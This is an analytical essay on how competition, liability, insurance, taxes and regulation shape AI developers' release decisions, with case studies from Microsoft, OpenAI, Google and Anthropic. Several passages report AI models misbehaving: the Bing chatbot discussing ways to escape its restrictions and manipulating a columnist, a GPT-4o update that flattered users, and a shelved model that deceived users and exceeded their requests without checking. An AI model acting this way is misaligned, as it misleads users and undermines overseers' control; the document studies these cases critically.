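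In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much a race might shorten AI development. In his illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they follow a shared rule on how much computing power they use for research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Gan attributes most of the hurry to the prize for finishing first, and less to each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. But he set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed, so the importance of the prize is partly built into the model. The prize's share of the extra risk also falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of calculating it, if the danger of racing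 at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Competition can also make companies wait too long. Choi and colleagues found that when two developers' models probably share the same flaws, each developer may prefer to let the other release first and learn from the result. This happens when the risk is fairly high and private tests are poor. At lower risks, the advantage of being first matters more, and both release too early.

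Economists also disagree with the finding that secrecy makes races safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and that both stop earning profits if a disaster happens. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible. Holding back is harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

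The two models reach different conclusions about secrecy because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. AI companies release new models several times a year and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to their situation. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a study of races between states, finds that rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but have more reason to hurry when they discover that they are close.

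Some evidence also comes from people playing such games for money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

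The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but behaviour hardly differed between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. People were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

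### Why a rival makes one's own risk look smaller

A developer can also argue that its release adds little danger because a rival will release a similar model anyway. The risk a developer's action adds to the risk others have already created is called its marginal risk.

The model in the earlier example has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1,000 billion catastrophe. Suppose a rival is 90% likely to release an equally dangerous model, and that the same criminals would use either one to do the same damage. The first company's release then adds risk only in the 10% of cases where the rival doesn't release its model. This reduces the added risk to 0.05% and the added expected harm from $5 billion to $0.5 billion. By this calculation, the release is now worthwhile even for a company that counts all the harm to society.

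The rival can make the same calculation. If both companies release their models, each has accounted for $0.5 billion of expected harm, or $1 billion together, although the total expected harm is $5 billion. If each is certain that the other will release, neither accounts for any harm. Both companies can calculate correctly, given what each expects the other to do, and still end up with a result that both would have preferred to avoid.

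The argument that a release adds little risk because a rival will release anyway is much weaker if the models have different flaws. If each has its own independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second release nearly doubles the total risk, and the rival's decision is almost no excuse. Releasing a dangerous model three months before a rival also gives criminals three more months to use it and everyone else less time to prepare. Before accepting such an argument, a board or regulator should ask whether the two models have the same dangers and how sure the company is that its rival will go ahead.

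*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of the largest AI companies said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. This is what the race models predict, though a company that simply wanted to keep going could say the same thing.

### Liability when a company cannot pay

The most obvious correction is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed a basic weakness of this approach. A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. It has too little reason to be careful, because any harm beyond its assets costs it nothing. The developer in the example could not pay $900 billion of the $1,000 billion.

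The legal standard can change a company's decision even if its assets stay the same. Suppose a precaution costs $0.45 billion and reduces the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The precaution would reduce its expected payments from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion. That $0.4 billion saving is less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't take it, although it would reduce society's expected losses by $4 billion.

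Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. If courts consider this precaution sufficient, taking it removes the company's whole expected payment of $0.5 billion, which gives the company a reason to take it. Negligence can therefore work better than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. But courts need to know what counts as reasonable care, and AI developers and researchers still disagree about which tests are enough.

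A company can also make it harder for the victims of an accident to collect damages. If it borrows heavily against its data centres, for example, its lenders can usually claim those assets before the victims can.

One solution is to require insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, but can make companies less careful if insurers can't. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $1,000 billion would charge at least $5 billion for a model with a 0.5% risk, and the company would not release it. If better safeguards reduced the risk to 0.1%, the price could fall to $1 billion and the release would become profitable. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguards worked, it would charge the same with or without them,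 and the company would gain nothing by adding them. Shavell also warned that such requirements can keep out companies that have few assets but whose work would benefit society.

No private insurer could cover a loss of $1 trillion. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators of large reactors must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which makes roughly $16 billion available in total. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

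This arrangement gives victims more money than one operator could, and it gives operators a reason to care about accidents at each other's plants. AI developers in a similar pool would have a reason to complain about a reckless member. But sharing the cost doesn't by itself make a company pay more for its own accidents, and capping the total leaves the public to bear any losses above the cap. A fund of $16 billion would cover less than 2% of the losses from the catastrophe in the example.

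The act was also meant to encourage the industry. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, describe it as a subsidy that reduced the cost of developing nuclear power. They worry more generally that strict liability rules would discourage useful AI research, because inventors receive only part of the benefit of a breakthrough. The same problem arises with the company that holds back a model worth $6 billion.

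### Taxes, approval and fines

Another option is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it causes to others. For example, a factory might pay a fixed amount for each tonne of smoke it emits. This works well when everyone can measure the smoke, but people disagree widely about how dangerous an AI model is.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) showed why this disagreement matters in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose the government would make a company pay for all the harm from a catastrophe, and the company could afford it. If the real risk is 0.5% but the company believes it is 0.05%, it expects to pay only $0.5 billion and releases the model. Underestimating the risk tenfold has the same effect as being able to pay only a tenth of the damage.

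A government could instead tax the developer in advance, based on its own estimate of the risk. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the government would also have to know what the developer believes to set the right tax, because the developer already takes some of the harm into account. Developers would have a reason to pretend to be more worried than they are, to lower their tax. An optimistic developer may also test a product on too many people, because it overestimates the chance that the results will be good enough for a full release.

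Guerreiro and colleagues propose replacing the tax with two decisions by a regulator. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the AI model or must test it on a limited number of people. After seeing the test results, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI model. In their economic model, this produces the best outcome for society even when developers hide their beliefs or can't pay for large damages.

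The result assumes that the regulator judges the risk well and wants what is best for the public, and that the developer can charge customers the full value of its product. If customers keep much of the benefit, as in the $6 billion example, a tax on harm alone would discourage some good releases, and the regulator would also have to count the customers' gains.

Bryan and Teodoridis prefer to avoid such approval rules in most cases. They argue that regulators know too little about new technology and should restrict it in advance only to prevent specific harms they can foresee, leaving the rest to liability after the fact. Nuclear power supports their concern. By 1962, American regulators accepted applications only for reactor designs they considered proven, which helped lock the industry into a design that many experts even then did not consider the best.

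The case for relying on liability is strongest for harms that a company can afford to pay for and that people can recover from. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer many times over, liability would cover only a fraction of the damage, and only after the harm was done. Requiring approval before release makes more sense for models that could cause such a catastrophe, even if the regulator sometimes makes mistakes.

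Weak safety rules can make a product less safe than having no rules. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a general AI developer whose model other companies adapt for uses such as medicine or law. Suppose that without any rules the developer contributes six units of safety and a medical company adds four, for a total of ten. A new law requires the medical company's finished product to have at least nine. The developer can cut its contribution to three because it knows the medical company will have to make up the difference. The product ends up with nine units of safety instead of ten.

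Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule has this effect in a broad class of such games. The effect occurs only when the required level of safety is no higher than what the companies would have provided anyway, and not when the rule applies only to the general developer. Suitable requirements for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer, because each can invest in safety without worrying that the other will do less. The model greatly simplifies safety by treating it as a single quantity that companies can add together. Still, the result is a good reason not to regulate only the companies that sell AI products to the public.

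Fines can also be too small to deter a company. New York's law on frontier AI, which takes effect in January 2027, allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in $1 million in less than eight minutes on average. If a company saved $50 million by breaking a rule and had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would need to be at least $200 million to make the violation unprofitable. A small fine may still embarrass a company or alert its customers.

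### What lawsuits have deterred

Lawsuits against technology companies have led to much larger payments, but most of them don't concern the danger of a new model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue for the third quarter of that year, to settle a case brought by authors because it had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was legal. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to pay for their books, but it doesn't give them much reason to test their models for longer.

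Cases about harm to users are more relevant. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Other families also sued. In November 2025 the company stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits may well have contributed to this, but politicians and regulators were also putting pressure on the company. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms, so other developers can't easily tell how much a similar failure would cost them.

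In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging among other things that the company had shortened safety testing to launch a model before Google. A ruling for the parents on that point would make rushing a release costly. But the case concerns harm to one identifiable user, whose conversations are on record. It would be much harder to prove that a particular model had helped an anonymous group attack a hospital, and the families of people killed in a global catastrophe might have no functioning court to sue in.

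A large penalty doesn't always change a company's incentives much. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. This was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, and the company had already told investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion. Its share price rose when the settlement was reported. The settlement also required Facebook to change how it supervised privacy, which may have mattered more than the money.

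### When safety is profitable

Companies sometimes have commercial reasons to make their models safer. A bank that lets an AI system move money needs it to follow instructions and protect customers' data. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that developers competing to sell coding assistants may make their models easier to control because programmers prefer models they can control.

Sukwoong Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, modelled a business that decides how widely to use an AI system and how much to spend on security. More capable systems are more useful, but the business may also give them access to more of its data and more power to act, so that a break-in does more damage. When security is expensive enough to matter, the best level of use in the model is

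*α* = *θ* + *µ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

Here *θ* is the system's capability, *µ* is how well the business has prepared for it (*µ* has a different meaning in the race model), and *λ* measures how much damage a break-in does. Suppose *µ* and *λ* are both 4. If capability rises from 1 to 4, the best level of use falls from 2 to 1, because the added danger outweighs the added usefulness. If better controls then reduce *λ* from 4 to 1, the best level of use rises to 5. A developer that can provide such controls could sell much more of its product.

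However, businesses don't always demand this protection, and they won't pay a developer to remove a danger they don't notice. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than the agents needed.

A good reputation can also be worth more than a quick release. Suppose a serious fault would cost a developer $20 billion in future sales, and there is a 5% chance that its new model has one. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the company would pay $100 million for a test that catches half of such faults. The incentive to protect a reputation is strongest when customers use a product often, can see when it fails and can easily switch to a competitor.

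Concern for reputation restrains developers less when the victims aren't their customers. A bank may leave a developer whose model loses the bank money, but it has less reason to leave one whose model helps criminals attack somebody else. Reputation also offers little extra protection against the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more in future sales than its business is worth, and damage to its reputation adds no further penalty if the disaster would already bankrupt it.

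Competition has mixed effects on companies that want to behave well. Bryan and Teodoridis describe work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on firms that care about both profits and ethics. Strong competition makes it harder to sell a product that is safer but slightly worse. But competition also reduces the profit a company could make by behaving badly, so it gives up less by doing the right thing. Having fewer AI developers would therefore not necessarily make each one more careful, especially if each then had more to gain from being first.

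## What past release decisions show about commercial pressure

Economic models predict that competition makes developers hurry, but we can't learn from them whether any real company did. Actual release decisions are better evidence, though they are easy to misread. If a company rushes out a chatbot that insults its users, the pursuit of profit may not be to blame, because longer testing might have missed the fault and a university in a hurry to publish might have made the same mistake.

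We can't tell from failures alone whether hurrying a release makes it more likely to go wrong. Suppose companies hurry 60 out of 100 releases, and one release in ten goes wrong whether or not it was hurried. Six of the ten failures will then be hurried releases, even though hurrying made no difference. We also need to know how many of the successful releases were hurried, but reporters rarely cover those.

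Internal documents can help show whether commercial pressure affected a release, because they record what decision-makers knew and what reasons they gave each other. Researchers can also compare a company's decisions before and after a rival appears, or compare many companies with different finances. However, most of what outsiders know about AI releases comes from leaks, often by unhappy employees, and from the companies' own explanations, which come from people with an interest in defending the decision.

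Google faced sudden competition when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that an internal Google presentation proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing such products. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The technology had hardly changed in the ten weeks since ChatGPT's launch, but Google now had a rival. ChatGPT's success had also given Google new information about the risk, by showing that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes.

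### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the next day. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Within days, users published conversations in which the chatbot argued with them and discussed ways to escape its restrictions. It also urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife.

Microsoft received warnings before releasing its Bing chatbot. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that during the company's tests in India the year before, the chatbot told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed", and that the complaint appeared on a Microsoft forum. OpenAI also warned Microsoft against rushing to put GPT-4 into Bing without more training, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about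 rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

Microsoft's executives said they needed the public's help to find such faults. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told the columnist that the faults "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). Yusuf Mehdi, who led consumer marketing, made the same argument. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises it, treating the difficulty of finding faults as a reason to keep such products in the lab for longer. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said that after he saw the chatbot, Microsoft had to build a "safety harness" before launching it, in an interview quoted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team.

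The complaint from India undermines Scott's explanation, because a tester had already encountered the fault. But it doesn't prove that the people who approved the launch had read the forum or knew how often the chatbot behaved this way.

There is also good evidence that Microsoft had a competitive motive. On launch day Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. The Journal reported that some Microsoft employees worried about ChatGPT drawing attention away from Bing. OpenAI had the same technology but spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. However, it had less reason to hurry, because it already had the most popular chatbot in the world.

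Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five questions, because the chatbot behaved worst in long ones. Microsoft could easily have added the limit before the launch if it had tested enough long conversations. The episode embarrassed the company but did little lasting damage, so it is better evidence of how Microsoft made the release decision than of the harm commercial pressure causes.

### One week to test GPT-4o

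OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. In a July 2024 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that some safety staff felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party for the model.

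A member of the testing team, who also spoke anonymously, defended the result. The team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities in advance, and the team member considered one week enough. But they admitted the timing was "squeezed" and said the team decided afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

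OpenAI and the employees who complained agree that the company fitted its tests of GPT-4o into a single week before a planned launch, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. Those employees had expected the model to pass, and nobody has linked it to the kind of catastrophe the tests were meant to guard against. This doesn't prove that the tests were adequate, because most models would probably pass a poor test too.

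OpenAI did take one sensible precaution against its own deadline. If the tests found anything alarming, it planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Alarming results would then have meant launching a somewhat worse model on the same date, so everyone had less reason to explain them away. The plan did less to help the Safety Advisory Group, which had to review the results and heard in advance that it would have little time.

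### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision in unusual detail. The company trains its models by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, such as accuracy and safety. The update added a measure based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new measure, along with other changes, weakened the influence of the main measure, which had limited flattery.

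Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who try out each model in what the company calls "vibe checks", said that the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to stop the launch because of that impression alone. It went ahead because users liked the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

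The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it checked whether people liked the model's answers, and training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had already taught the model to give answers people liked. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the expert testers.

OpenAI presents its decision as misplaced trust in what users wanted, but later reporting makes it look more commercial. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that people who tried the update were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. They wrote that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that it aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This target came six months after the April update,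 so it can't have caused the decision, but it does show that OpenAI's managers cared about daily use as a business goal.

If a company judges updates by whether users return, commercial pressure can affect a release without anyone arguing that profit matters more than safety. An employee who says "the users prefer it" may sincerely be thinking of the users. A charity that judged its chatbot by popularity could make the same mistake, although it would have less reason to choose that measure.

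OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or sycophancy, even if the user tests looked good. Users could see the flattery for themselves, and OpenAI could withdraw the model because it ran on the company's computers. If criminals had copied a model and were using it in secret, the misuse would be hidden and the company could not withdraw the copy.

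### Shorter tests and late reports

In 2025 several developers released models without the safety reports that usually accompany them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate report because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

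When a company publishes a safety report after launch, outsiders can't check the safety work until people are already using the model. The company may still have tested the model properly and on time. A launch brings in revenue and a safety report doesn't, so a busy company has a reason to finish the report last. A staff shortage would also delay the report, but the company decides how many people work on it.

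In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its newest model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Competition had grown a great deal in between, which fits the theory that rivals make a company hurry. The tests had also changed, and OpenAI said that automation had made them more efficient. But one person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months, so faster tests may not fully replace longer testing.

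### Finished models that companies held back

Companies have also delayed models that were ready, or nearly ready, to sell. They usually cite safety, but a delay can have other explanations. The company may be short of computing power, or the model may have faults that would annoy customers. Announcing the delay may also be good publicity, because a model that is too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking such publicity in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of today's models.

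In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone could download and run. Sam Altman explained that once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, "they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported. AiNews noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released a powerful open model, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own. But before the release in August, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking and published the results, which it would have had little need to do if it only wanted to catch up with a rival.

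The restricted releases of 2026 involved more money. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. This may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 1 September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the release. Two days later the company launched Astra with stronger protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

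The slowdown therefore lasted 27 days in public. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came out in the same week that Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models. These dates don't show whether OpenAI finished its safety work just in time or whether the rival launches helped it decide that the work was finished.

A few weeks later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond users' requests without checking with them. Publicity is a poor explanation for this decision, because a company would hardly benefit from people thinking that its model deceives users, even if it may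 benefit from them thinking that the model is powerful.

Commercial self-interest explains more of the decision. Businesses don't want to give a model access to their files and accounts if it exceeds its instructions, so releasing it could have lost OpenAI customers. The company could also keep selling the earlier version of Astra, which reduced the revenue it would lose by canceling the new one. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety when the danger also threatens its customers. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the danger fell entirely on other people.

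Independent experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a model's rollout but couldn't assess it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, said the published information did not reveal how likely the model was to cause harm. He also found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

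Google followed on 30 September, two days after OpenAI's decision. For the time being, it gave only a limited group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The announcement was less risky for Google than it would have been a month earlier, because customers couldn't get the newest OpenAI model either.

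Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by profit. In August, days before OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic then paused on 30 November, 11 days after it listed its shares. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted six more weeks to improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. It also limited its employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

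Amodei called such delays "costly". At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $0.8 billion in sales. That is a lot to pay for publicity, though the company could recover some of it if customers waited for the new model. Limiting employees' use is stronger evidence that publicity wasn't the motive than limiting sales, because it slows the company's own work and customers would never have noticed if employees had kept full access.

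Anthropic also had strategic reasons for the delay. Amodei said he wanted to show that responsible practices were possible and to use "market-like forces" to spread them. If rivals copy the delay, the industry becomes safer and Anthropic keeps its place in it, so the motive is only partly selfish.

Investors' hopes put pressure on companies to release models. In Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, critics argue that the money at stake will always outweigh safety. Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion to go into expanding AI over five years. The delays of 2026 are evidence against the strongest form of the critics' claim, since companies gave up sales. But most of the delays lasted weeks, and the companies had other models to sell in the meantime.

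### Airlines with thin profits

Older industries offer better statistics, because they have more companies and officials have counted their accidents for decades. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) used data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether less profitable airlines had more accidents the following year. Rose measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax.

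Accidents are rare and come in whole numbers, so Rose used a Poisson model, which statisticians designed for counting rare events:

expected accidents = *D* × exp(*a* + *b* × *m* + other factors).

*D* is the number of departures in thousands, *m* is the previous year's operating margin, and *b* measures how strongly the margin affects the accident rate. The constant *a* sets the general level of risk. The other factors include flight length, the airline's experience and whether it flew in Alaska, where accidents were much more common.

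Rose estimated *b* at −0.97. An airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, a typical amount of variation, could expect about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The standard error was 0.54, so the estimate falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Good management might make an airline both earn more and crash less, without one causing the other. To account for this, Rose also compared each airline only with itself in other years. The estimated effect became larger and more precise, so good management probably doesn't explain all of it.

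Small airlines seem to account for most of the link. The same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents among the smallest airlines in the study, but had no clear effect among the largest. Less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 show a similar pattern. Each extra percentage point of margin reduced reported incidents at small airlines by 4% to 8%, whereas the largest airlines reported more incidents when profits rose. Incident figures are less reliable because a careful airline may report problems that a careless one keeps quiet about.

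Rose suggests that financially weak airlines might be less safe because they may be unable to borrow money for maintenance and training, or may have less to lose if an accident bankrupts them. Large airlines may behave more consistently because regulators watch them more closely.

These results don't show that competition made flying more dangerous, because an airline can face strong competition and still have enough money for maintenance. The United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, quotes a passage in which Rose found that accident rates afterwards were close to the earlier trend or slightly below it.

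However, Brigham Young University reports that a later study by its researcher Peter Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found that airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety to reach a target. But they may be more tempted to save a little money when the company is close to its target than when it is far away, much as an AI developer may be most tempted to shorten its tests when the launch date is close.

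### Nuclear plants run for profit

The lesson from American nuclear power is almost the opposite. Until the late 1990s, most plants belonged to utilities whose prices were set to cover their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that almost half of the country's 103 reactors went to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

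*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. Suppose unsafe events fell from 10 to 6 at the reactors that were sold and from 10 to 8 at the others. General improvement in the industry would explain 2 of the 4 fewer events at the sold reactors, and the sales might have caused the other 2.

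Hausman found that the reactors became safer after the sales. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power that indicated a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Workers also received less radiation. Electricity generation also rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Hausman's explanation is that nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever an accident or malfunction stops a plant. A profit-seeking company therefore has a strong reason to maintain its equipment, whereas a utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose.

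The size of this effect is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods in research on emergency shutdowns. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically reliable once they left out 2008 and 2009. This weakens the claim that profit made the plants safer, but it isn't evidence that profit made them more dangerous.

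Hausman also warns that the worst accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their risk directly. Owners still need strict regulation, because the law limits what they would have to pay for such an accident. The explanation for the improvement also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. That explanation may not hold at a plant that is about to close anyway, because its owner has few future profits to protect. Rose's struggling airlines may have been in a similar position.

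The two studies are compatible, because Rose looked at companies that were short of money and Hausman at companies with a stronger incentive to make it. The profit motive can make a company safer if an accident would quickly interrupt its sales, while a shortage of money can make it less safe because it can't afford precautions or has little future business to lose.

By this reasoning, AI developers should be careful about faults that their customers notice, which fits the quick withdrawal of the flattering update and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. But nuclear plant owners also face a regulator that can shut them down, whereas US frontier AI laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. Based on Rose's results, a regulator with limited staff might also look first at developers that are running out of money or falling behind.

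### How much the AI cases can prove

The AI cases show that launch dates and popularity with users have affected particular decisions. At OpenAI, people on both sides of the argument described the compressed testing in 2024, and the company explained why it ignored its testers in 2025. At Microsoft, there is good evidence of the motive, but its effect on the decision is inferred. These cases don't show how often commercial pressure leads to a bad release or how much harm it has done.

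Repeating Rose's study for AI would be difficult. Rose had 726 yearly records, covering roughly 980 accidents, and still couldn't say confidently whether the effect on accidents differed between large and small airlines. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and most of the cases above involve OpenAI, partly because its employees have talked to reporters more than those at most other developers. There have also been few serious incidents, and each model differs from the last much more than one airliner differs from another.

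Researchers could still learn a lot from records that companies already have. For each release, they would need the original launch date, the number of days testers had, any objections the testers raised, and the dates of rival launches. They could then check whether tests get shorter when a rival is about to launch. Releases that went well would be as useful as those that failed, so researchers would not have to wait for a disaster. The incident reports that California and New York require would not be enough, because companies file them only after something has gone wrong.

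## Voluntary promises to hold back, alone and together

AI companies gave up sales when they delayed models in 2026, but nobody could be sure beforehand that they would. A company can try to remove that doubt in advance with a self-binding commitment, a promise that restricts its own choices later, when temptation or pressure will be greater. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

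Ulysses expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a promise can fail even if nobody's wishes change. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, defending the houses becomes the sensible policy. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

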